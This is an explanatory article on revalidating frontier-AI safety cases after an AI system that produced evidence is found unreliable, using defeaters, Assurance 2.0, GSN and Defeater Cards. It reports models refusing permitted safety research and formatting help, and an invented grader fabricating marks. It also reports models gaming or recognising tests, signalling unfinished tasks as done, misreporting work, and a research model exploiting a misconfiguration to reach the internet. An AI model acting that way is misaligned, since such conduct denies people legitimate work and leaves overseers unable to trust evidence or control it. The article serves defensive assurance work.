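# Revalidating a safety case after the AI that produced its evidence is discredited

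## Safety cases and the evidence that AI systems now write for them

A safety case is an organised argument, backed by evidence, for the claim that people can safely use a system for a particular purpose in a particular setting. The British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965 (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026), and engineers now also write them for cars, military aircraft and health care systems. Since 2024, AI developers, academics and government institutes have been working out how to write them for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. The readers of a safety case are usually decision-makers, such as a board considering whether to release a model or a regulator considering whether to license one.

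Much of the evidence in a safety case comes from tests and analyses, and AI systems now do a good deal of that work. If one of those systems turns out to be untrustworthy, the developer's argument reads as well as it did before, but nobody knows which parts of it still hold. Revalidation means checking whether the safety case still supports each claim, and restoring that support where it has been lost. No AI developer appears to have published a full revalidation. The methods come mostly from older safety engineering, research on AI-produced research, and regulators who had to reopen approvals after a test laboratory lost its credibility.

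### The parts of a safety case

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) names four components of a safety case: objectives, arguments, evidence and scope, which includes assumptions. It also sketches what an early case for a current model might contain. The outline below follows that sketch, except for the two red lines, which are illustrative.

- Top claim: the model does not pose an unacceptable risk, where "unacceptable" means a probability of 10⁻⁷ or more per year of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths.
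- Context: anyone with a free account can use the model through an API, and an AI assistant watches the traffic and flags suspected violations to a member of staff.
- Step of argument: a model that crosses none of the capability red lines is unable to cause such an event.
- Claim A: the model is below the red line for help with biological weapons. Evidence items: an evaluation report with its script, and a report by outside red-teamers, people who try to draw harmful behaviour out of a system.
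- Claim B: the model is below the red line for cyber-attacks. Evidence item: a second evaluation report.
- Assumption: a year of better prompting and tooling will not add more capability than a stated buffer allows. Once it does, the developer must write a new case.

A claim is a statement that is either true or false. A side claim is a condition that a step in the argument depends on. For example, the step from A and B to the top claim works only if the red lines cover every route to a disaster of that size. Each evaluation report also depends on a side claim that is easily overlooked, which is that the person or system that scored the answers scored them properly.

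Suppose an AI system scored the biological weapons evaluation, and the developer later learns that its scores are unreliable. The model on sale has not changed and may be as harmless as everyone thought, but claim A has lost one of its two evidence items. If the red-team report is not enough on its own, or if the red-teamers relied on the same AI, claim A is now unsupported, though not necessarily false. Buhl and colleagues presume that a system is unsafe until a convincing argument shows otherwise, so a claim that loses its support cannot stay in place merely because nobody has disproved it.

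Buhl and colleagues note that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work. They add that practitioners mostly consider safety cases effective, while critics think they give false assurance because a bad one is hard to spot.

### Three ways of setting one out

In a Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) diagram, goals hold the claims, strategies explain how a goal breaks down into smaller goals, solutions point to the evidence, and context boxes fix the setting. Feakins and colleagues cite evidence from 2014 that three quarters of UK military aircraft had a GSN-based safety case. The top goal in their worked example is that a frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact. The example places two hazardous events under that goal: deceptive alignment (a model that behaves well in training while pursuing some other aim) and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear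 weapons. The argument for each covers controls in development, in deployment and afterwards. A solution in GSN is only a reference to data or results, so a diagram of the small example would have a node for the evaluation report but none for the AI that did the scoring, unless its author added one.

The claims-arguments-evidence notation (CAE) puts more weight on the reasoning between nodes. An argument node sits between a claim and the material beneath it, and its author has to explain why that material establishes the claim. Omitting this explanation is a common fault. Feakins and colleagues object to a published cyber case in which the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattack rests on evidence with no argument in between.

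Assurance 2.0 is a stricter method built on CAE. In *Assurance 2.0 in a Nutshell*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) allow only five kinds of argument step and ask that the subclaims and the side claim together deductively entail the parent claim. If they don't, the author must flag the step as inductive and treat it with special care. Authors also record defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a claim, an evidence item or a step. A finished case may leave a defeater unrefuted only if the owner accepts it as a residual risk. The aim is a judgement that no credible new information would change, and news that an AI invented a test result is such information.

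Bloomfield and Rushby also split the use of evidence in two. A "measured claim" states what the evidence is, for example that the model failed 97 of 100 laboratory-protocol questions. A "useful claim" above it states what the evidence means, for example that the model cannot guide a novice through the work. To weigh the support that evidence E gives to a useful claim C, they suggest measures from confirmation theory, among them one due to I. J. Good:

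log [ P(E | C) / P(E | not C) ]

The likelihood ratio compares how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true with how likely it would be if the claim were false. If a dangerous model is as likely to pass a test as a safe one, a pass has a ratio of 1 (a logarithm of 0) and provides no evidence about whether the model is safe.

### Cases for frontier AI, and their critics

Most published safety cases for frontier AI are sketches, meaning arguments a developer could make, with some of the evidence still missing. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) lists earlier work. Goemans and colleagues (2024) wrote an inability argument, which holds that the model could not do the harm if it tried. Korbak and colleagues (2025) wrote a control argument, which holds that the safeguards would work even against a model that tried. Balesni and colleagues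 touched on arguments that a model is trustworthy.

The debate sketch comes closest to the problem of discredited evidence because it concerns an AI research agent inside an AI company that might sabotage research by producing false results. The agent works in an offline datacentre for perhaps twelve hours and sends back something like a research paper. Its developers have trained it by making two copies argue over answers before a judge, in a game designed to make honesty the winning strategy. The safety argument needs four claims: that training came close to the game's equilibrium, that the agent errs in at most a small fraction of cases at that equilibrium, that continued training stops this fraction from growing in use, and that the setting can tolerate errors at that rate. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues do not think anyone can make a strong argument this way yet, mainly because nobody knows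 how to guarantee that a model is not holding back strategies during training.

Their fourth claim looks hardest to defend when the agent's papers are themselves safety evidence. An error rate is tolerable only if a few wrong answers do little damage, but one wrong answer about whether the next model is dangerous could decide whether that model is released.

Google DeepMind has gone further than a sketch and published a case that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro cannot cause severe harm by scheming, meaning covertly pursuing aims its developer did not intend. According to the case, severe harm would require both situational awareness and stealth at the level of the most skilled humans, and the model lacks at least one of them. Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues spent about four person-months examining the case with Assurance 2.0, and reported the results in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's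 Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026). They praised its clear top-level claim, thoughtful evaluations and openness about some of its weak points. They also found that it left "severe harm" undefined and defeaters unresolved, and that it was unclear whether the case had informed the decision to deploy.

Their most damaging objection concerns the first branch. Showing that a model lacks stealth does not show that it cannot do severe harm, because ordinary mistakes under ordinary oversight can do severe harm without any stealth. In 2012 an erroneous code deployment at the trading firm Knight Capital sent over four million orders to market within 45 minutes and lost more than $460 million, and in 2024 a faulty CrowdStrike update crashed 8.5 million Windows machines.

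Feakins and colleagues criticize the whole literature on alignment safety cases. They argue that alignment researchers justify safety cases by pointing to the industries that already use them, and that this justification fails if the researchers do not also adopt those industries' techniques. They find that the main omission is attention to a system's whole life. An aircraft engine is safe to fly because of design decisions made over years, with testing as one step among many, whereas alignment safety cases tend to infer safety from a developer's failure to find problems at deployment.

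They call the alignment literature immensely influential and a valuable way of thinking about deployment risks, and they grant that its evaluation methods are rigorous. They also accept that many quantitative techniques from established assurance, especially formal methods, will probably struggle with large neural networks, and that frontier AI has no body of industry standards from which to derive safety requirements. These concessions weaken the charge a little. If nobody can yet design a hazard out of a model, heavy reliance on testing partly reflects the state of the science. It is still a weakness, and it makes discredited test results more serious for a frontier AI developer than for an aircraft maker, which has design evidence to fall back on.

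Developers' practice has changed since then. OpenAI argues in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated September 28, 2026, that structured safety documentation should be a condition for continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and earns reward for success. The company treats full safety cases as "an aspirational north star" and doubts that they can soon be as rigorous for AI as for aviation. Its guidelines answer the complaint about deployment but leave the opposite gap, since they cover reinforcement learning and neither internal nor external deployment, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. They also recommend keeping transcripts of agents' activity in write-once storage, which nobody can later edit, and this would help anyone who has to revalidate a safety case.

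OpenAI had paused frontier AI training after a research model exploited a misconfiguration to gain limited internet access. Singh reports in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* that training restarted on October 1 with additional safeguards. By November, OpenAI counted safety cases among the processes it had introduced (*Managing frontier AI risk*, 2026).

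### How much of the evidence AI produces

Barrett and colleagues describe precursor pathways to harm, in which a model already in use inside a company weakens the company's safety infrastructure, either deliberately or because staff rely on it too much, and a later model exploits the weakness. This can happen only where AI systems contribute to safety work, as they do at the leading developers.

Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) wrote in January that existing Claude models help Anthropic build the next ones. The models generate training data, write research code, monitor the actions of AI agents on the company's infrastructure and assess the alignment of trained models. Any of this work can end up in a safety case, and the alignment assessments can do so directly. Anthropic recognises the danger in its published risk analysis of Claude Mythos Preview, a model that its staff used heavily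 for coding and data generation. The analysis gives altering the results of AI safety research as an example of how a model could raise the risk of later harm.

Treutlein and colleagues tested one part of this arrangement by checking whether Anthropic's pre-deployment audit would catch models trained to sabotage the company but not to hide it. A human working with an automated auditing agent identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither of two benign models. This is reassuring about open sabotage, but the study did not test concealed sabotage, and the result depends partly on the reports of another AI, the auditing agent.

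OpenAI says that teams of its strongest models continuously test their own containment by trying to reach the live internet, break through security boundaries or contact agents they should be isolated from. Using the strongest models makes sense, since a weaker model's failure to escape would prove less. But a report of "no escape found" supports a claim of containment only if the models tried their best and reported what they found. Outside testers provide some check. Singh reports that METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, announced in October that they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system.

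OpenAI also announced in November 2026 that four outside organisations would make assessments "complementing our safety cases", as quoted in the blogger thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. One of them, Apollo Research, is to examine four claims: that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not elicit it, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. If the third or fourth claim proved false, much AI-produced evidence would also be in doubt. Thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but thinks they are getting less than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive had promised.

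### Four grades of discredit

A discredited source is an AI system, laboratory or tool whose outputs people no longer accept without checking them. The right response depends heavily on why an AI was discredited, and the reasons fall roughly into four grades: proven falsification, gaming of tests, systematic honest error, and suspicion without proof.

Good's measure helps tell them apart. In an invented example, a model below the red line passes the evaluation behind claim A 95 times in 100, and a model above it passes 5 times in 100. A pass then favours the claim by 19 to 1, a weight of about 1.3 in base-10 logarithms.

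Proven falsification means that investigators have shown the AI altered or made up a result. If the AI would have written "pass" whatever happened, the likelihood ratio drops to 1 and the weight of evidence to 0, so the report is not evidence for or against claim A. Other results often come into doubt too, because an AI that falsified one may have tampered with others, and investigators cannot rule this out using logs the AI wrote itself.

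When an AI games a test, by exploiting a flaw in the scoring or by behaving well because it recognised the test, the scores may be accurate but no longer support the broader claim that rests on them. Repeating the same test is pointless, since it would probably produce the same pass. The AI that games a test need not be the one being tested. A research agent told to build a safeguard that passes some evaluation can game that evaluation too.

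An AI can also be consistently wrong in one direction without intending to be. Suppose the grader misreads half of all failing runs as passes. A model above the red line now passes about 52 times in 100 and one below it about 97, so the ratio of the two pass rates falls from 19 to just under 2. A pass is then much weaker evidence that a model is below the line, but it still has some value, and people can measure the loss by marking a sample of the answers again. Systematic honest error is the easiest of the four grades to deal with, as long as the error really is honest.

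The grade of suspicion without proof applies when the developer has learned something that makes dishonesty plausible, perhaps that the same model deceived users on other work, but has found no altered result. Nobody can then estimate how likely a dangerous model would be to pass, so the safety claim is contested and, for now, unsupported. An investigation may well begin at this grade and move to another as facts come in.

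The exact numbers are not very trustworthy. The two reviewers on Barrett's team who tried confirmation measures on DeepMind's evidence valued the discipline of the exercise but found no direct use for its outputs.

### What the UK AI Security Institute observed

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested whether four current models would sabotage safety research (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*). The models were Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5. Each played a research assistant inside a frontier AI company and was given tasks such as generating training data or choosing monitors for another model, each with chances to do the work badly on purpose. The researchers varied the goal of the research, the kind of work, whether the model was helping to change itself, and whether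 it worked alone or with a user.

The researchers found no instance of sabotage. An AI grader flagged a small share of the transcripts. People reviewed a subset of these and judged every flag to be false, mostly because the model had given reasonable grounds for a less than optimal choice. The researchers could not completely rule out that some of these choices were sabotage, but they thought occasional misunderstanding was a better explanation.

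Sonnet 4.5 and the early Opus 4.5 frequently declined safety research that they described as inappropriate or concerning, such as work to reduce a model's self-preservation behaviour. Outside the tests, Sonnet 4.5 also declined to help an AISI researcher format the scenario descriptions for the study. Open refusal leaves a visible gap in the evidence, which is much better than a false entry. But in autonomous runs, the two models often called the tool that signals a completed task without having done the task, seemingly because it was the only way out of the loop. A pipeline that accepted this signal without checking it would record work that had not been done.

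The study provides more evidence about some of the four grades than others. It found systematic honest error in its own evaluation setup. Besides the grader's false alarms, the AI that ran the scenarios (Sonnet 4.5, also one of the four models under test) sometimes rewrote harmless tasks to sound worrying, which increased refusals. For example, it changed a request to improve a model's mathematics into a request to make the model solve pupils' homework instead of teaching them. The researchers traced this to a line in the prompt that told the evaluator to find misalignment, and ran further scenarios without that line.

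The institute found that models sometimes suspected they were being tested, which is a precondition for gaming a test. Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that it might be under test in 26.5% of cases without a reasoning step and 36.3% with one. For the early Opus 4.5, the figures were 12.7% and 17.1%. On ordinary coding tasks, the models could barely distinguish the institute's simulation from real use, and the best reached 62% accuracy. They recognised the sabotage scenarios far more easily, largely because the stakes were so high. Models that mentioned a test often went on to treat the situation as real, so a mention does not show that a model changed its behaviour.

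The finding of no sabotage is evidence against falsification, but it has known limits. Souly and colleagues note that a model might sabotage only when highly confident of not being caught, or only in response to a trigger they did not try. They also had no access to GPT-5's reasoning. The four models are several releases old by late 2026, and a newer one has given more cause for concern. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September after internal tests, and thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes the *Wall Street Journal*'s account that the model was not always honest with users about what it had and had not done. The account describes a model misreporting its own work, but does not prove that it falsified safety evidence. Even without proof, any safety analysis that such a model had contributed to before the tests would be suspect.

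## Recording the discovery as a defeater

A developer who learns that an AI source is unreliable should immediately record the doubt in the safety case as a defeater, before knowing how much of the case is affected. Until the developer does so, the case will still show every claim that rests on the source as supported. The defeater's effect depends on which part of the argument it targets.

In an invented example, the model answers 100 laboratory-protocol questions in the biological weapons evaluation behind claim A, and an AI grader marks the answers. The grader reports 97 failures, which the developer cites as evidence that the model is below the red line. Weeks later, an engineer compares the report with the file server's access log, which the grader could not edit. The engineer finds that the grader never opened 22 of the 97 answers it had marked as failures and had made up those marks.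 The grader also marked the cyber evaluation behind claim B.

### Rebutting, undermining and undercutting

A reason can support a belief without guaranteeing it, and the American philosopher John Pollock distinguished two ways such support can fail. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe the conclusion is false, while an undercutting defeater breaks the connection between the reason and the conclusion. In his best-known example of undercutting, someone sees an object that looks red, then learns that a red light is shining on it. This gives them no reason to think the object isn't red, but its appearance no longer supports the belief that it is. Later writers on argumentation added undermining defeaters, which are reasons to doubt the evidence or premise itself, and safety engineers adopted all three terms.

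Each kind could arise against claim A:

- Rebutting: outside red-teamers get the model to guide a novice through a dangerous protocol.
- Undermining: the grader made up some of the marks.
- Undercutting: the marks are correct, but the model recognised the test and answered badly on purpose, so its failures say little about its ability.

Distrust of a source normally undermines the evidence it produced. The line between undermining and undercutting is less firm than the list suggests, because it depends on how the author words the evidence. If the evidence item reads "the model failed 97 questions", the access log undermines it. If it reads "the grader reported 97 failures", it is still true, and the log undercuts the step from the report to the model's ability. Under either wording, the log gives no reason to think that the model is dangerous, because the model may well have failed all 22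 questions that the grader skipped.

*A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) sorts the defeaters in six published safety arguments into seven categories. The closest to a discredited source is "evidence validity", which covers anything that compromises the trustworthiness, reliability or completeness of evidence. Its sub-types are machine learning, data drift, inadequate metrics, and testing and validation. In one example, the tests that set a drone's maximum wind speed did not include turbulent winds. The examples all concern incomplete or outdated evidence, so a developer who uses the taxonomy will probably have to add a sub-type for sources that invented their results.

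The taxonomy also lists arguing from ignorance, which means calling a claim true because nobody has proved it false. A developer commits this fallacy by defending claim A on the ground that nobody has shown the model to be dangerous. It is the same mistake to declare claim A false because its evidence has been discredited.

### When misconduct makes a claim false

*Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) gives each claim one of three statuses: true, unsupported or false. For a useful claim, such as "the model cannot guide a novice through the work", the status depends on how well the evidence distinguishes the claim from its opposite. A strongly positive value of Good's measure makes the claim true, a value near zero leaves it unsupported, and a strongly negative value makes it false. Once the developer can no longer rely on any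 of the grader's marks, the report's weight is zero and the claim is unsupported.

However, if investigators recover genuine marks that an AI replaced, and those marks show that the model answered correctly, the recovered marks are themselves evidence against claim A.

Misconduct counts directly against a claim about the AI that misbehaved. One claim that Apollo Research is to examine for OpenAI is that models have not attempted subversion during internal use, and a single confirmed attempt would make it false. Assurance 2.0 represents this kind of conflict with an exact defeater, whose own claim is the negation of the claim it points to. The author has to declare that relationship because software cannot easily tell when one sentence in ordinary language negates another.

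Claims about a model that the discredited AI helped to train fall in between. Suppose the grader also wrote training data for a new model, and the safety case claims that nobody tampered with that data. Suppose the developer would expect to find made-up marks in 1 project in 50 where the data were clean, and in 1 in 5 where an AI had tampered with them. Good's measure is then log (0.02 / 0.2), or −1 in base 10, so the misconduct is real evidence against the claim. If the grader had only tidied the formatting of the data, under supervision, the two frequencies would be much closer together and the measure close to zero. Nobody has such frequencies for AI systems, but Bloomfield and colleagues do not require numbers, and it is still useful to ask how much more we would expect this misconduct if the claim were false.

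An unsupported claim needs new evidence or a better argument, while a false one may require changes to the model, its safeguards or its training data. But both can have the same effect on a release decision. Bloomfield and colleagues point out that if a top claim reads "the argument establishes that the system is safe", "unsupported" has the same practical meaning as "false".

### Working out the statuses in Assurance 2.0

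The rules for assigning statuses start at the bottom of the case and work upwards.

1. A claim with nothing beneath it is unsupported. An assumption counts as true if its author has marked and justified it as one. If an evidence item is present, the measured claim directly above it counts as true.
2. The useful claim above that is true if the measured claim and any side claim are true and the evidence weighs strongly in its favour.
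3. Higher up, a parent claim is true only if all its subclaims and its side claim are true. In any other case it is unsupported.
4. A defeater that nobody has investigated is called a doubt. It makes the claim it affects unsupported at once, whatever else supports that claim, and so blocks the claims above it as well. If it points to an evidence item or a step of argument, the affected claim is the one directly above.
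5. Investigation can refute the defeater, and the case then reads as if the defeater were absent. If investigation sustains it, the affected claim stays unsupported until the developer revises the argument, and perhaps the system, or accepts the flaw as a residual risk.

A fabricated report in the file passes the presence test in step 1 just as an honest one would, so the claim it supports counts as true by default. Bloomfield and colleagues chose this default deliberately. They assume that evidence and reasoning are sound unless a defeater points to them, because a defeater can record the reason for an objection and an empty tick-box cannot. As a result, a fabrication that nobody has flagged does not show up in the safety case.

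In the example, the engineer attaches the doubt "the grader did not read all the answers" to the biological weapons report. The measured claim becomes unsupported, then claim A, then the top claim. This happens before anyone confirms the finding, which seems right for a case that supports a live decision. A false alarm will block the top claim too, but investigators can refute it and keep the refutation on file for the next person with the same worry.

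The form of each step explains why a false subclaim does not make its parent false. Bloomfield and colleagues read a step as a logical implication:

side claim ∧ subclaim 1 ∧ … ∧ subclaim n ⊃ parent claim

This means that the parent is true if everything on the left is true. If something on the left is false, the parent may be true or false, and inferring that it is false would be the fallacy of denying the antecedent. Suppose the red-teamers show that claim A is false and the model is above the red line. The top claim, that the model poses no unacceptable risk, may still be true if good safeguards stop anyone from misusing the model. But the argument no longer supports that claim, so the developer would need a different one.

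Partial answers do not clear a doubt. Bloomfield and colleagues illustrate this with a new electric light whose safety argument covers the bulb, the switch and the wiring. A reviewer objects that any of the three may work now but fail soon. Evidence that the bulb is a long-lasting LED answers the objection for the bulb, but nobody has looked into the switch or the wiring, so the objection remains open and the top claim unsupported. A developer who has people mark the 22 unopened answers, and confirms that all 22 are failures, is in much the same position, since nobody has checked the other 75.

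A claim is unsupported both while a doubt about it awaits investigation and after an investigation has sustained the doubt, so a reader cannot tell the two cases apart from the claim alone. The defeater's status shows which case applies, and therefore whether the investigators or the people who wrote the main argument have work to do.

Developers could abuse the option to accept a defeater as a residual risk. Once they formally accept it, the rules treat the defeater as false, and the claim it was blocking can return to true without new evidence. The method does require a written justification that the risk is tolerable, given its likelihood and impact. It is hard to see how anyone could write one for the made-up marks while claims A and B both depend on the grader.

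### Challenges in the GSN standard

The Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), whose volunteers maintain Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), added a notation for doubts in its *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard Version 3* (2021). SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Standard Changes from Version 2 to Version 3* (2021) links the addition to Charles Haddon-Cave's criticisms of bias in safety cases, from his inquiry into the 2006 loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod over Afghanistan. The addition, called the dialectic extension, has two main elements. A dashed "challenges" arrow runs from a goal or solution to any node or link, and a large cross marks a node or link as defeated.

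SCSC warns that it is "all too easy" to challenge an evidence item that is valid in its own right when the real problem is the inference from it. If the marks were made up, the fault is in the evaluation report, so the arrow should point to the solution that cites it. If the model gamed the test, the report is accurate and the arrow should point to the link between the report and claim A. However, in GSN, several links beneath one goal form a single, indivisible inference. Claim A has two evidence items, so a challenge to the inference would also apply to the red-team report. Giving each report its own subgoal avoids this.

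The standard also uses some of Pollock's vocabulary differently. In its guidance, a "rebuttal" is a challenge with a supporting argument, and "undercutting" means challenging with additional facts, whichever part of the case is challenged. According to a footnote, another section of the standard uses the words in yet another way. An author working in GSN would do better to write out the defeater in full than to rely on the label.

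The larger difference from Assurance 2.0 is in how to decide how far a defeat spreads. SCSC leaves this to expert judgement and suggests recording the reasons in the text that accompanies the diagram. In one of its examples, a goal rests on three others, covering the product, the process that made it and its record in the field. Counter-evidence defeats the field goal, and the experts judge that the parent is weaker but still valid. Under Assurance 2.0, the parent would be unsupported until its author rewrote the argument to rest on the other two.

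Even the effect of a new challenge is partly a matter of choice. SCSC's example process marks the target as defeated as soon as someone challenges it, and removes the mark if a counter-challenge succeeds. SCSC adds that another process might leave the challenge open while people consider it, so a team has to agree on its convention beforehand. A tool may not apply that convention automatically. *Dialectic Extension*, a documentation page for a text-based GSN tool, describes authors marking each defeated element themselves.

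Bloomfield and colleagues say that GSN has no "unsupported" status. That is true of its formal notation, but the standard's guidance does describe one goal as undefeated yet "unsupported", with the gap still to be resolved. The stricter rule looks safer for the first days after a discovery, because an expert who judges the remaining evidence to be enough is assuming that it does not come from the same source, and nobody yet knows whether it does. GSN's flexibility becomes more useful once people have checked the source.

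### Attaching a doubt to something the diagram does not show

Both notations have shapes for claims, reasoning and evidence, but none for the person or system that produced the evidence. An engineer who wants to record "the grader is unreliable" therefore has no obvious shape to attach it to.

One solution is to attach a separate defeater to every item the grader produced. Each item then has its own history, and investigators can clear the items one by one. This works for a handful of reports, but with 40 it becomes laborious. An oversight is also dangerous, because any report that nobody flags keeps its default status and its claim still counts as true.

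The other solution is to attach a single defeater to a shared side claim, such as "reports by model A are accurate", on which every step that uses those reports depends. That one defeater then makes all the dependent claims unsupported. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest that the adequacy of the tools that generated the evidence could appear in a side claim, or in extra reasoning between the measured claim and the useful one, though they add that the question needs more practical experience. The wording of the measured claim matters too, because "the model failed 97 questions" already assumes that the grader was accurate, which makes the side claim redundant, while "the grader recorded 97 failures" describes only what a document contains.

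In GSN the nearest equivalent is an assurance claim point, a small black square that leads to a separate argument for confidence in an item or a link. SCSC gives the example of an insulin pump whose safety argument cites a design document. The confidence argument for that document includes a claim about the word processor that produced it. Two reasons support the claim: nobody has reported relevant faults in the software, and tests of the finished pump should reveal a defect in the document. If an AI grader replaced the word processor, the discovery would remove the first reason, and only the second would support the claim.

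A shared side claim works best if it is in place before the discovery and authors link each report to it as they file it. A developer who adds the claim after the discovery must first list everything the source produced, just as they would to record separate defeaters.

The side claim can also be worded too broadly. "Reports by model A are accurate" is a universal statement, so one bad report makes it permanently false, and every accurate report by model A stays blocked too. Developers can avoid this by splitting the side claim into narrower ones, for example one for each evaluation or each version of the grader. They can also start with a shared side claim that blocks everything in scope on the first day, then replace it with narrower claims as investigators learn which reports they can trust.

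### Stating the scope

A defeater needs a stated scope so that people can tell which evidence it affects and try to refute it. For example, "The grader cannot be trusted" is too vague for any investigation to settle. A usable statement covers at least four things.

- Model version. The statement should name the exact version and, if possible, its prompt and tools. In the UK AI Security Institute's study, a single line in the evaluator's prompt caused harmless tasks to come out sounding sinister. That fault belonged to a configuration, and withdrawing trust from the whole model would have been excessive.
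- Dates. The period should begin when the faulty version came into use. The date of the first proven error is too late a start, since it mostly reflects where people happened to look.
- Kinds of task. An AI that made up marks may also have written code and summarised transcripts. These need separate entries, because the evidence about them differs.
- Grade of discredit. One source can have different grades for different tasks.

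In the example, the statement might read: "Grader G, version 2.1, made up marks in the biological weapons evaluation (proven falsification). We accept none of its marks from 3 March to 12 May 2026 without separate support. We also suspect its code and summaries from the same period, but have no proof."

The boundaries will often be guesses at first. Boundaries that are too wide hold up work that depends on good evidence, but where the top claim concerns a catastrophe, it is worse to make them too narrow and leave bad evidence in the case. It therefore makes sense to start wide and require a positive reason for each reduction. Having found nothing wrong in April counts as a reason only if someone properly examined the evidence from April.

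### A completed Defeater Card

In *Defeater Cards*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) propose a standard form for recording all this. They reviewed 46 papers, identified 16 items that a defeater's documentation should include, and grouped them under six questions: what, why, who, when, where and how. The card below applies their form to the invented grader.

| Part of the card | Entry |
|---|---|
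| Metadata | ID: GRD-01. Tag: made-up marks. Type: evidence validity. Version: 1.0. Date: 12 May 2026. Status: open. |
| What? | Affected node: the side claim "marks by grader G 2.1 are accurate", which supports claims A and B. Description: the grader recorded marks for answers it had not opened. Source: an engineer's comparison of the grader's report with the server's access log. |
| Why? | Rationale: an AI that made up 22 marks may have made up others. Underlying assumptions: the access log is complete, and the grader had no other way to read the answers. Severity: high, because claim A loses one of its two evidence items and claim B its only one. |
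| Who? | Automated: a script that compares file names, with no AI involved. Human: an evaluation engineer and a biosecurity specialist. |
| When? | Trigger: unknown. Frequency: 22 of 97 reported failures in the one evaluation examined so far. Phase: evaluation before deployment. |
| Where? | Component: grader G 2.1. Context: marking of capability evaluations, 3 March to 12 May 2026. |
| How? | Mitigation: people mark the answers again, and the affected claims stay unsupported meanwhile. Reliability: a second person marks a sample independently. Limitations: new marks will not explain why the grader made up the old ones. Residual risks: not yet known. |
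| Comments | The grader's operator suggests that the answers may have been in a cache. Nobody has checked this yet. |

The card does not quite fit a discredited source, and someone filling it in quickly could easily put the AI in the wrong field. "Source" means how somebody found the defeater, and "Who?" covers the people and tools that examined it. The discredited AI belongs under "Where?", as the affected component. The "Automated" field is also useful here because it would show whether the discredited AI helped produce the entry that is supposed to clear it.

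The underlying assumptions may be the most valuable field. If the grader had read the answers from a cache, the access log would have the same 22 gaps, and they would not be evidence of falsification. Writing down the assumption that the grader did not use a cache gives the investigators something definite to test. Gohar and colleagues report a similar benefit in their example of a drone that combines several sensors to detect other aircraft. The safety argument treated the extra sensors as a safeguard, but filling in the card revealed that badly calibrated sensors can reinforce one another's errors.

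There is little evidence so far that the cards help in practice. Gohar and colleagues present two worked cases and leave user studies for later. Their drone card also shows how easily errors can occur, because the affected claim is labelled G1.2 in the text but C3.2 on the card, with slightly different wording. They warn of "defeater hacking", where a team fills in cards for minor problems and leaves out the serious ones so that the case looks well tested.

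The developer has to update the card as the investigation progresses. If someone shows that version 2.0 of the grader also skipped answers, the developer should widen the scope in a new version of the card and keep the old one, so that reviewers can see which decisions people made while the narrower scope applied.

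## Tracing which claims depend on the source

After recording the defeater, the developer has to find every claim it could affect, which engineers call impact analysis. In the running example, the developer can do this by eye, because the grader marked two evaluations and each supports a single claim. This is harder in a full-size safety case, where one report may support several claims in different places.

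Much of the later work on this problem builds on the method in Kelly and McDermid's *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance*. They talked to safety engineers at Rolls-Royce, who had trouble seeing the indirect effects of a change because their written safety cases obscured the dependencies. The method therefore uses a Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) diagram, which shows each recorded dependency as an arrow that people can follow.

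### Crossing out and following the arrows

Kelly and McDermid divide the work into a three-step damage phase, in which engineers find out what a challenge affects, and a recovery phase, in which they repair the argument.

1. Recognise the challenge. This can be difficult because the safety case itself may not have changed. Kelly and McDermid give the example of a warning buzzer in British train cabs. The safety argument assumes that drivers respond to it, but drivers who hear it too often may learn to cancel it without thinking.
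2. Express the challenge on the diagram. The engineer finds the evidence, context item or top-level requirement that the challenge concerns and puts a cross over it.
3. Propagate the challenge. The engineer follows the arrows from the crossed-out element to everything that it might affect.

The third step has fixed rules:

| Challenged element | What the challenge may affect |
|---|---|
| Solution (evidence item) | Every goal that relies on it |
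| Goal or strategy | The goals and strategies above it, everything directly beneath it, and its fit with its stated context |
| Context, assumption, justification or model | Every element it is attached to, and everything beneath those elements |

Any element the challenge reaches is also treated as challenged, so the engineer applies the rules again from there. For AI-produced evidence, the challenge mostly travels upwards, from a report to the claims that rest on it. It travels downwards if an AI wrote the claims. For example, if an AI worded claim A too loosely and people tighten it, the reports beneath it may be accurate and still not support the new wording.

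The context rule marks the most of the case, because everything beneath a goal inherits the goal's context. In the safety case outlined at the start, the context of the top claim includes an AI assistant that monitors the traffic for violations. If investigators find that the assistant has been ignoring violations, the rule marks the entire case. Most of the marked parts will turn out to be unaffected. Claim A, for example, is about what the model can do, which does not depend on the monitoring. The assumption about a year of better prompting and tooling may be harder to clear, especially if the developer estimated the buffer from traffic that the assistant had screened.

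Kelly and McDermid separate the potential effect of a challenge from its actual effect. Their rules identify only the potential effect and are deliberately pessimistic. An engineer then examines each element they mark and decides whether the challenge matters there. Kelly and McDermid advise writing the reason for every "no impact" decision on the diagram, since a wrong decision can hide the full consequences of a change. After an AI has been discredited, the note should also name whoever made the decision, in case it was the same AI.

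The second step has a gap when the source is an AI. Kelly and McDermid expect challenges from outside the argument, through its evidence, context or requirements. But an AI that helped write the safety case may also have chosen how to break the top claim into smaller ones. If it did, the engineer should put a cross on the strategy itself and apply the propagation rules from there as usual.

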